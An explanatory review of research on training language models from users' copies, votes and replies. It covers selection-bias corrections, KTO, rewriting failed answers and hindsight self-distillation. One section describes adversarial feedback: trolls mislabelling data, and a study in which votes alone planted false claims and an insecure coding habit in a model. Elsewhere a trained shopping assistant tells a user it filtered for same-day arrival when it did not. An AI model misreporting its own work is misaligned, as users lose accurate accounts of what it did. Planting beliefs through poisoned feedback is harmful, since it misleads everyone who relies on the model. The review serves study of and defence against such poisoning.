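The corrections help most when users rarely copy answers. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM beat the simplest approach by about 0.65 when simulated users copied 10% of the answers they liked, and by about 0.10 when they copied 90%.

### Is the corrected reward model unbiased?

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective they would use if they could see users' true preferences. The theorem assumes that the group probabilities are correct. But the method calculates those probabilities from its own estimates of liking and propensity, so knowing that they are correct would require already knowing the answer. The theorem shows that the truth is a consistent solution, but not that training will find it.

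Many other solutions are also consistent, because the copies determine only the product of g and t. A copy rate of 48% fits 80% liking with 60% propensity as well as it fits 60% liking with 80% propensity. Starting from 80% liking and 60% propensity, w is 0.62, and 48 + 0.62 × 52 gives 80 again, so the update doesn't correct the wrong answer.

The starting values can even determine the result. A simple version of the method has one value of g and one of t for each kind of answer, all starting at 50%. Repeated updates bring both g and t to about 69% for factual questions and about 24% for open conversation. The product of g and t is correct in both cases, but the method attributes half of the difference in copying to the quality of the answers, when all of it comes from users' habits.

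Something outside the log has to establish which network estimates liking and which estimates propensity. The real networks also receive the text of the answers, which might help if different features of the text predicted liking and propensity. But both networks receive the same text, and the training formulas stay the same if liking and propensity are swapped.

The experiments don't settle this, because the copying was simulated. The researchers labeled answers in rating datasets as liked or disliked, depending on whether their ratings were above or below the median, then hid some of the liked labels at random. A liked answer was equally likely to count as copied whatever its topic, so the tests lack the contrast between factual questions and open conversation that motivates the method. The simulated users were also twice as likely to be disposed to act if they liked the answer, although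 the proof assumes that disposition doesn't depend on liking. ImplicitRM's higher scores show that it handles hidden labels well, but they are little evidence of how it handles propensities that vary from task to task.

The downstream safety test also depends on the simulation. Wang and colleagues used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 93% of responses were safe with ImplicitRM, compared with 84% when the reward model had treated silence as dislike. But in this dataset a "liked" answer was a less harmful one, so the simulated users copied safe answers. Some real users in Liu and colleagues' study instead praised models for giving in to harmful requests.

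### Information from outside the log

Votes have the same problem as copies, but with one more unknown. Suppose that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and receives 50 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. All of the following would produce exactly those votes:

| Users who were satisfied | Satisfied users who voted | Dissatisfied users who voted |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 14% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 80% | 6% | 50% |

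Morandi and Viswanathan point out that there are only two equations for the three unknowns. To solve for all three, they assume that typically about 7% of satisfied users vote and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to. Their statistical model treats these numbers as rough guides and lets them vary by topic.

They tested it with simulated votes on 10,232 answers, 62.5% of which were good according to GPT-4's scores. Of the votes, 26% were positive. Weighting by each topic's response rate raised the estimate only to 38%, because it corrects for some topics attracting more votes but not for unhappy users voting more within a topic. The model with the added assumptions estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Versions without these assumptions were off by 22 to 33 percentage points.

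The interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions of the simulation, but it was typically about 40 points wide. The test was also favourable, because the assumed response rate for satisfied users, 7%, was exactly in the middle of the simulated range of 2% to 12%. When the simulation made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to vote, the model's estimate was off by 12.5 points and the raw average by only 2.5. A developer who wrongly assumes that dissatisfied users are more likely to vote can therefore end up with a worse estimate than the raw average.

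Asking a random sample of users would supply the missing information more directly. Suppose the developer picks 1,000 open conversations at random and asks each user whether the last answer was good. If everyone responds and 600 say yes, users like about 60% of such answers, give or take 3 points. The copy rate of 6% then implies a propensity of 10%, which the developer can use to correct millions of unprompted copies of the same kind. An always-visible thumbs button can't provide this estimate, because users choose when to press it.

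Random requests don't remove selection bias if most people ignore them. If 300 of the 1,000 users respond and 180 say yes, the share of all 1,000 who would say yes could be anything from 18% to 88%. The developer could narrow this range by sending some randomly chosen users a reminder or offering them a reward, and checking whether the extra respondents give different answers. Making the copy button more prominent for a random group would be less useful. If copying rose from 6% to 12%, the developer would learn that users had become twice as likely to copy an answer they liked, but users might still like anything from 12% to 100% of the answers.

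Researchers can also pay people to judge a random sample of the answers that users ignored, as Xu and colleagues did. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend using a small set of human-judged answers to check any correction. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained on 94,428 thumbs reactions from users classified 80.7% of messages correctly, while one trained on 22,928 crowdworker judgments classified 88.8% correctly. The test used messages on which three crowdworkers had agreed, so it favoured the model trained on crowdworker judgments. Outsiders also don't know what the user needed, so their judgments may replace selection bias with a different error.

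### Users who try to steer the model

All these corrections assume that users react honestly, but some give feedback to change the model. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) divided users into "helpers", who label messages correctly, and several kinds of "trolls". Simulated users submitted about ten messages each and labelled them safe or unsafe, and the researchers trained a classifier on 200 of these messages.

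The most successful of several filters trains a model on part of the data and checks its predictions against users' labels in the rest. It removes everything from users who disagree with the model too often, then any remaining labels that disagree. The table shows the classifier's error rate on clean test data.

| Users in the training data | No filter | With this filter | Perfect removal of bad labels |
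|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Half reverse most of their labels | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Half label everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Half submit only subtly unsafe messages, labelled safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

Judging a user's whole record helps because someone who gives one malicious label will often give more. When half the users reversed most of their labels, removing only individual suspicious labels left an error rate of 19%, and removing only suspicious users, with all their labels, left 23%. But none of the filters improved on ordinary training in the last case. Nobody in that dataset had labelled a subtly unsafe message correctly, so the training data had no correct examples to offset the wrong ones.

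The filter also hurts honest users. Against the trolls who reversed labels, it found 83% of the bad labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were bad. In a real product, people with unusual but sincere preferences would also often disagree with the model, and removing their feedback would bring back selection bias.

*BlenderBot 3* said that Meta planned to use such user-level filters when training the bot further. When Xu and colleagues applied one to the real thumbs reactions, the reward model's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0%. The improvement may be small because hostile users still gave fairly honest feedback. In hostile conversations, crowdworkers rated 81% of the messages users liked as good, compared with 36% of those users called off topic.

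A more patient attacker might try to plant particular content. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user who could only write prompts and vote on answers could influence what a model learned from feedback. In one multiple-choice test, the share of answers that accepted a false claim about a made-up animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so routine checks might not reveal the problem.

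Adding honest feedback gave little protection against malicious votes, whose effect depended mainly on their number rather than their share of the total. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false statement 34% of the time before the attack and 73% after it, even when ordinary feedback outnumbered malicious votes by a hundred to one. Hillel and colleagues suggest that malicious votes all push in the same direction, while most honest votes concern other subjects and so don't cancel them.

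The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. False facts rarely appeared with ordinary amounts of malicious training examples, and appeared in only 16% of answers when half of 10,000 examples were malicious. An insecure coding habit was easier to plant, probably because the model already knew it, and appeared in 60% of open-ended programming answers. The main tests used a small open model, and the researchers couldn't examine the safeguards of commercial products.

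Some corrections for selection bias make manipulation easier. With inverse propensity weighting, a piece of fake feedback in open conversation counts ten times as much as it would unweighted, because real feedback there is rare. Developers can limit the size of these weights and the total influence of any one account, though an attacker may have many accounts. They can also compare users' votes with independent judgments before training, especially on subjects that few people ask about, where there is little honest feedback to contradict a false claim. Hillel and colleagues told major AI companies about the weakness, but they didn't test any defence.

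## Training a model on users' replies

Finding a complaint in a log doesn't yet improve the model. The developer still has to turn the complaint into a change in the probabilities of the model's answers. Researchers have tried four main ways of doing this, which differ in how much of the reply they use. Suppose that the user who got the 45-minute traybake writes "No, I wanted something that takes under 30 minutes":

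| Method | What the model trains on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad labels | The traybake recipe, labelled bad | The label doesn't identify the fault |
| Retrospective learning | Usually nothing, because the best version keeps only accepted answers | The model can't learn an answer it never gives |
| Rewriting | The traybake recipe, paired with a better one that a model wrote after reading the complaint | The better recipe is a guess at what the user wanted |
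| Hindsight self-distillation | The traybake recipe, with a separate correction for each word | The model has to understand the complaint |

### Imitating praised answers

The simplest way to use replies is to train a model to imitate the answers that users praised. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this with 8,448 answers from the LMSYS collection and three open models of 1.4, 2.8 and 7 billion parameters. Before and after training, each model wrote the last answer in conversations from another dataset. A person who didn't know which version had written which answer compared 100 pairs per model and preferred the trained version 69%, 81.5% and 77% of the time.

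These wins were easy to get because the starting models were raw pretrained models that couldn't yet hold a conversation, so training on almost any chat would have helped. The researchers checked this by training the 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of randomly chosen LMSYS answers. Three automatic judges preferred that model to the raw one 64%, 68% and 75% of the time. They preferred the model trained on praised answers to the raw one 70%, 72% and 78% of the time. Most of the improvement came from learning to chat, and selecting praised answers added three to six points.

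Errors in extracting feedback may have hidden part of the benefit. When the researchers tried a version of their extractor that looked only for praise and rephrased requests, half of what it labeled as praise was something else.

### Learning from unpaired labels

Imitating good answers makes no use of complaints, which are far more common than praise. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can't easily use them either, because it needs a better answer to the same request. The method in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) needs only a label of good or bad on each answer, so it suits logs in which every request has one answer.

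KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, the outcome is how much more probable an answer has become since training started:

r = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where x is the request, y the answer, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the starting model. The reference point z is an estimate of how far the model has drifted in general. With σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), the penalties are

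good answer: λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

bad answer: λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z − r))].

The developer chooses β, which controls how quickly the penalty levels off, and the weights λ_D and λ_U. Suppose β is 0.1, both weights are 1 and z stays at 0. The traybake recipe, which was labelled bad, starts with r = 0 and a penalty of 0.5. If training lowers r to −10, the penalty falls to 0.27. In a 200-token recipe, this change in r makes each token about 5% less probable on average.

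The reference point, z, discourages indiscriminate changes to the model's behaviour. If such changes raised the probability of good answers, z would rise as well and the penalty would hardly fall. To estimate z with little computation, the program pairs each request in a batch with the answer to a different request, averages the r values of these pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero.

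The curve σ is nearly flat at both ends, so in KTO, answers whose r is far from z have little effect on the model. When β(r − z) is 5 or −5, the effect is less than 3% of its maximum. This is useful if an answer with r far below z was labelled "good" because the user's reply was misread. But the model may also never learn from a correct label on a difficult request.

The weights compensate for unequal numbers of labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight of the good answers be 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data has 15 complaints for every instance of praise, so each praised answer would need 15 to 22.5 times the weight of a criticised one. Any answer mistakenly labelled as praised would get the same extra weight.

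Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with KTO after discarding 90% of the good answers, and it matched or beat DPO trained on the full set of pairs. On another dataset, they kept only one answer per request, so KTO had 72% less data than DPO. The KTO model won 63% of comparisons against reference answers and the DPO model won 60%, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers made the labels by splitting existing preference datasets into good and bad answers. The tests therefore show that KTO can work without pairs, but not that it works with labels inferred from users' replies.

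Don-Yehiya and colleagues took their 7-billion-parameter model, which they had already trained on answers that users praised, and trained it further with KTO. For bad examples they used only answers that users had called wrong, and they discarded some of these to balance the data. Before this step, the three judges preferred the trained model to the raw one in 70%, 72% and 78% of comparisons. Afterward, the figures were 74%, 75% and 79%. The complaints seem to have helped a little, though there was no control with randomly assigned labels.

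When users disagree about an answer, KTO with equal weights moves the model towards the majority's choice. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that this conflicts with many theories of fairness. If most users dislike long recipes, the minority who want every step explained will get shorter ones too.

### A model that labels its own past

Many of the LMSYS answers came from stronger models than the ones Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained, so some of the gain may have come from copying better models. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, ruled this out by training a model only on its own past interactions, with no stronger model to label them.

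The experiment used a game in which a person and the model see the same ten tangrams, abstract shapes that might look like a bat to one player and a spaceship to another. The person knows which three to five are the targets and describes them in writing. The model can only select and deselect shapes. The game succeeds when the model has selected all the targets and nothing else, and fails if that hasn't happened after 20 turns.

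The researchers first trained IDEFICS2-8B, an open model that accepts images and text, on 25 games between people. Paid players then played about 330 games with it. Afterwards, the original IDEFICS2-8B labelled each of the model's turns positive or negative, based on the turn and what the player wrote next. The researchers retrained the game-playing model on the positive turns from all rounds so far, then used the retrained model in a new round.

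Recognising a complaint such as "not again" is much easier than playing the game. When people checked a sample, they found that more than 90% of the turns labelled positive had drawn a positive or neutral reaction.

Over six rounds, the share of successful games rose from 31% to 82%, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. Pairs of people always succeeded. Players' instructions became shorter in the early rounds, so some of the improvement could have come from players learning how to talk to the model. To test this, the researchers brought back the initial model during the last round. It succeeded in 33% of its games, so nearly all of the improvement came from training.

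Chen and colleagues also tried two methods that used negative turns, KTO and a simple form of reinforcement learning, but both did worse than imitating only the positive turns. One KTO version started to produce meaningless commands such as "Deselect select", perhaps because the researchers kept fine-tuning the same copy of the model. Rejections are also uninformative in this game, because ten shapes allow 1,024 possible selections and ruling one out barely narrows down which is right.

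Learning only from accepted turns requires the model to succeed sometimes. Its 31% success rate was high enough here, but a model that never suggested a quick dinner would have no accepted examples of one to learn from. Feedback in the game was also unusually easy to interpret, because there was one correct outcome and players had to respond to each move to reach it. Chen and colleagues expect that their model improved only at this game and probably lost some of its other abilities.

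### Rewriting the answer that failed

When users complain about an answer, they often describe the better one they wanted. The log doesn't contain that better answer, so *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write it, which produced the pairs of better and worse answers that DPO needs. GPT-4 applied a version of the SPUR rubrics to each user message in 148,715 WildChat conversations and found dissatisfaction in about 13,600 of the conversations.

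For each piece of feedback, GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, such as shorter answers. It then answered the original request again with this summary in its instructions. Because some users want harmful things, the instructions also said that the response should be safe. The new answer became the preferred one and the answer the user had complained about became the rejected one, giving 20,281 pairs.

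In a second version of the dataset, the small model being trained wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without. Small models followed the summaries less reliably. Only about half of their preferred answers matched the user's wishes, compared with over 70% of GPT-4's. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 check the pairs and discarded those that failed, which left 9,000 to 12,000 pairs for each model.

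The comparison dataset was UltraFeedback, a popular set of prompts for which GPT-4 picks the better answer without information from users. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Model | Before training | Own answers, user feedback | Own answers, GPT-4's choice | GPT-4 answers, user feedback | GPT-4 answers, GPT-4's choice |
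|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 29.0% | 27.2% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 30.1% | 28.8% | 34.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 42.6% | 38.3% | 39.4% | 40.6% |

User feedback did better in five of the six comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to the feedback, but the two datasets also contain different requests, which could also explain a gap of this size. WildFeedback's requests come from real conversations with several turns, while UltraFeedback's come from collections of instructions.

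On 540 test requests from WildChat, the GPT-4 judge preferred the Llama 3 model trained on user feedback 45.5% of the time and the one trained on UltraFeedback 38.8% of the time. When the judge also saw a summary of what the user had wanted, the first figure rose to 50.8%. Including the summary makes the test a fairer measure of whether the model satisfies users, but summaries of the same kind had shaped the training answers, so a mistake in how GPT-4 interprets complaints would affect both the training and the test.

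### What the complaint adds

Jin, Xu and colleagues, a team mostly at Meta, ran a more direct control in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). They also paired failed answers with rewrites, but in one version of the experiment the model wrote its new answer without seeing the old one or the complaint. The difference between the two versions measures what the complaint contributed.

The researchers selected the WildChat messages in which users tried again with feedback, which made up 26.5% of all user messages. Llama-3.1-8B revised the failed answers, and an existing reward model discarded rewrites that scored lower than the originals. They also had a language model summarise each user's history as a "persona", for example someone who likes statistics and concrete evidence. They included the persona in the prompt during training so that the model would learn to connect a user's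 history with the answers that user prefers.

Most requests are not followed by a complaint, so Jin and colleagues developed a second method for these. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and the reward model scores each one using the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. The control for this method used the same reward model without the persona.

To test the new model, the researchers held out the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 read each user's earlier conversations and judged whether that user would prefer the new model's answer or ChatGPT's original one. The table also gives results on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests.

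| Training | Held-out users | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Rewards without the persona | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Rewards with the persona | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

Rewriting with the complaint raised the win rate for held-out users by 19.5 points, compared with 13.8 for rewriting without it. On the two general benchmarks, the complaint added about one point or less. The persona added 3.4 points for held-out users and almost nothing elsewhere. User information therefore seems to help a model satisfy particular users more than it improves answers in general. The model trained on rewrites made without the complaint still benefited from users' complaints, because they determined which requests it trained on.

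Without the filter, training on the rewrites improved the result for held-out users by only 2.5 points, compared with over 20 points with the filter when the model also saw the persona at test time. Jin and colleagues attribute the small gain to low-quality prompts, harmful feedback and feedback that contradicts the user's earlier requests. Their method therefore still needs a reward model that can detect bad rewrites, and the quality of that reward model limits what the trained model can learn from users.

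Another weakness is that the users were complaining about ChatGPT's answers, not Llama's. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to go between them, so a user's request to "add some numbers" might follow an answer that already has plenty of them.

In a small human evaluation, ten participants each judged 50 turns and preferred the trained models to the original Llama 73% to 74% of the time, but they didn't compare the trained models with the controls. Jin and colleagues also report that rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users in that experiment were simulated, and they pointed to the faulty step in a maths solution using paid annotators' labels. The result therefore shows what accurate complaints could do, but real users may not find the faulty step.

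### Hindsight self-distillation

Rewriting uses the complaint to produce a second answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues use it to correct the first answer token by token, and need neither a reward model nor a rewrite. They calculate how probable the model finds each token of its answer, first from the conversation so far and then with the user's next message added to the prompt. The prompt describes this as a future message that should guide the answer. The learning signal for token i is

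A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)],

where x is the conversation before the answer, o the user's next message and y_<i the tokens of the answer before token i. A positive signal means that the token looks better in hindsight, and training makes it more probable. A negative signal makes it less probable.

In their example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the signals might be:

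| Token | Probability without the objection | Probability with it | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |

The comma gets most of the penalty because the answer should have ended there. "YES" gets a small boost. KTO would have penalized the whole answer, making "YES" less probable too.

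On average, these updates move the probabilities the model assigns without seeing the objection towards those it assigns after seeing it. Training one model to imitate another's probabilities is called distillation, and here the same model produces both sets. If the user's next message is unrelated, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4, it hardly changes the probabilities, so the training signal is close to zero. The developer therefore doesn't need a separate program to decide which messages contain feedback, at least when the model can tell which ones do.

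The researchers trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, without using its rewritten answers. The conversations contain about 50,000 interactions, each made up of the conversation so far, an answer and the user's next message. In the table, IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and the hard prompts are maths and coding tasks from a newer version of Arena-Hard.

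| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B, before preference training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

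Most of the gains are small. The largest is Qwen3-4B's on AlpacaEval, but the same model got worse on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less able to interpret users' replies. Similarly, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that feedback is useful only if it is informative and the model can interpret it. Difficulty interpreting replies could explain the drop on hard prompts, but not why the smallest model gained the most on AlpacaEval.

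The gains didn't come from copying the logged answers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead of the selected ones, its AlpacaEval score rose to 50.7, a gain about half as large as before, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Selecting conversations with feedback therefore helps, although the method can run without that selection. Neither control shows how much of the gain would remain if each answer were paired with a different user's reply.

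### When another model wrote the answers

The method assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers, but those in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. This mismatch biases the update, because each fault appears as often as those models produced it, rather than as often as the model being trained would.

Suppose 30% of ChatGPT's answers open with a needless disclaimer, but only 1% of the new model's do. Complaints about disclaimers will then be 30 times as common in the training data as they should be. The data won't include complaints about faults that only the new model has, because no user ever saw its answers.

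The standard correction multiplies each example by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, here one thirtieth. That requires the probabilities ChatGPT assigned to its own answers, which aren't public. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried to approximate them by training a stand-in on the logged answers, but doing so made no meaningful difference, so they accepted the bias. A company that trains on conversations with its current model would largely avoid the problem, as Chen and colleagues did by retraining after every round.

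### Does the method maximise what users want?

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that, under idealised assumptions, hindsight self-distillation maximises the user's hidden reward, meaning the value that the user places on an answer. Let r(x, y, o) be the reward when the user follows answer y with message o. The first assumption is that users tend to send messages that come with a higher reward:

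p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) · e^(r(x, y, o)).

The second is that the model treats the message as evidence, as Bayes' rule prescribes:

π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y).

The signal for a whole answer, averaged over the messages that the user might send, then equals

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y),

where r(x, y) is the average reward of the answer and Z is a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

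The result is weaker than it sounds because Z depends on the answer, so a small Z can give an answer a high signal even if the user doesn't value it. The second assumption also gives the wrong result for complaints. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "YES" and "YES, water is wet", and users object to 1% of the short answers and 60% of the long ones. By Bayes' rule, an answer that draws an objection is 98% likely to be the long one. The long answer's signal is then log(0.98 / 0.5), or about +0.7, so training would reinforce the answer that the user rejected.

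The real method avoids this because it prompts the model to use the objection as guidance for a better answer, rather than to guess which answer provoked it. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

### Adapting to one user

The same updates can fit a model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to simulate a user who wanted concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners, and updated Qwen3-4B as the conversations went on. The updated model beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. In another run, the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. In a third experiment, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn, such as avoiding emojis, without losing the earlier ones.

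The model would learn more slowly from real users, because most people seldom mention style, whereas the simulated user was told to comment on the style of each answer and nothing else. Qwen3-8B, which played the user, also judged the summaries it had commented on, and the researchers told it to ignore factual errors. The experiment therefore shows that the model can quickly learn a clearly stated style preference, but not whether its answers stay accurate.

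Hindsight self-distillation stores a user's preference in the model's weights, so a company would need separate weights for each user, and users couldn't easily see what the model had learned about them. Jin and colleagues' personas are instead text given to a shared model, which users could inspect or delete.

### Replies and purchases in an online shop

In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) applied hindsight self-distillation to logs from the shopping assistant of JD.com, a large Chinese retailer. A language model first classified what each user did next, discarded changes of topic, and wrote a short explanation of what the user had probably disliked. The copy of the model that provided the hindsight probabilities received this explanation along with the reply and the original answer.

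The researchers also used reinforcement learning on sessions that ended in a purchase, rewarding the model for ranking the purchased product near the top of its recommendations.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Purchased product ranked first | Problem resolved, according to an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.4% |
| Replies only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Purchases, then replies | 42.1% | 60.2% |

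The model learned what to recommend mainly from purchases and how to respond mainly from replies. The replies helped most when users added a requirement that the assistant could have inferred. When users directly criticised an answer for ignoring something they had already said, training on replies alone left the success rate at 52.3%, though there were only 65 such test cases.

The judge was the same model that had interpreted the users' replies for training, and one of Zhang and colleagues' examples suggests that it was too lenient. A user asked for men's outfits that could arrive the same day. The original assistant offered several that would arrive the next day, and the user left without buying anything. After training, the model told the user that it had filtered for same-day arrival, but it recommended sets from two of the same brands, which the original answer had listed as arriving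 the next day. The judge marked the problem as resolved.

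## The dispute over whether users' replies improve models

Most of the gains from training on users' replies are measured against a model without that training, so they don't show how much the replies themselves contributed. A developer who knows that an answer failed could ignore the complaint and have a better model answer the request again. Liu and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with using the complaint and found that the complaint often added nothing. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied that complaints do help and that automatic judges fail to detect the benefit.

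### Using the complaint or starting again

Liu and colleagues took about 1,000 exchanges each from LMSYS and WildChat in which a user had complained about an answer. GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the models in the logs, wrote two new answers to each request, one based on the request alone and one based also on the failed answer and the complaint. A reward model then scored the answers twice, once with the complaint added to the request and once without. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named answer won.

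| Comparison | LMSYS, scorer saw complaint | LMSYS, scorer didn't | WildChat, scorer saw complaint | WildChat, scorer didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch v. failed answer | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| With complaint v. failed answer | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| With complaint v. from scratch | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

The low figures in the columns without the complaint are partly inevitable. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan, a recipe with lentils instead of beef suits that user better, but a scorer shown only "a pasta recipe" has no basis for preferring it. The columns with the complaint are the fairer test. On LMSYS the result was roughly a tie, since 48% of 1,000 pairs is within sampling error of half, and on WildChat the answers written with the complaint lost slightly.

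However, the model that was given the complaint was also given the failed answer, while the other model started from scratch. The first model may have kept too much of the weak answer, which could have cancelled out any benefit from the complaint.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers to 20,000 requests from each collection. The models were trained to give the improved answer in response to the original request, before any complaint. GPT-4 scored them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are more complex and about five times as long. Higher scores are better, and WildBench scores can be negative.

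| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, random requests, from scratch | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, failed requests, from scratch | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, failed requests, with complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| LMSYS, KTO on praise and complaints | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
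| WildChat, random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, failed requests, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, failed requests, with complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |
| WildChat, KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |

For the same failed requests, using the user's complaint raised MT-Bench scores in three of four cases and lowered WildBench scores in all four. Vicuna scored below its untrained score on WildBench. Mistral's WildBench score fell the most, from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildChat data, but was still far above its untrained score. KTO raised all four of Mistral's scores, one only negligibly, but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score on both collections.

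Focusing training on requests whose answers had drawn complaints didn't reliably help either. When new answers were written from scratch, these requests were better training material than random ones for Vicuna on MT-Bench, but they were worse for Mistral and never helped on WildBench.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the split between the benchmarks but didn't test either. Targeted corrections may help with easy questions but not with hard ones. Alternatively, the long WildBench requests may already state what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow stated ones less closely. The second explanation fits their training data, in which many of the target answers contained things the request hadn't asked for.

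### Errors planted in good answers

Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed answers with known faults to measure what complaints contribute. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four flawed versions of each answer, 2,000 in total. One version swapped cause and effect, one left out a crucial detail, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a logical condition. In one example, a command that should delete inactive accounts from a database lost its final condition and would have deleted every account.

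Gemini also wrote three short user complaints about each error. The strongest gave the correction, the next identified the problem, and the weakest only stated that the answer was wrong. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each flawed answer with and without a complaint. The models received the flawed answer in both cases, which removes the imbalance in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

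The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. In both tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had resolved the issue. In a separate comparison, it was given the request and the two revisions, but not the complaint, and chose the better revision or declared a tie.

| Reviser and data | Resolved without complaint | Resolved with complaint | Judge preferred the informed revision, all pairs | Judge preferred it where only it resolved the issue |
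|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 27.2% | 54.6% |
| Qwen, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 51.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 35.0% | 54.0% |

The resolution rates for planted errors are for complaints that included the correction, whereas some of the real complaints did not. (For Qwen on planted errors, the paper's tables list 49.2% and 80.8% instead, which is still a gain of a little over 30 points.) Complaints that only stated that the answer was wrong helped less, with Gemini resolving 89.7% of the planted errors and Qwen 59.5%.

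The claim that judges are biased against feedback is based on the last column. When Gemini fixed a planted error only with help, the judge chose the corrected answer barely more than half the time. The judge did better on Qwen's revisions, probably because errors that are too hard for a small model are easy for a much stronger judge to spot.

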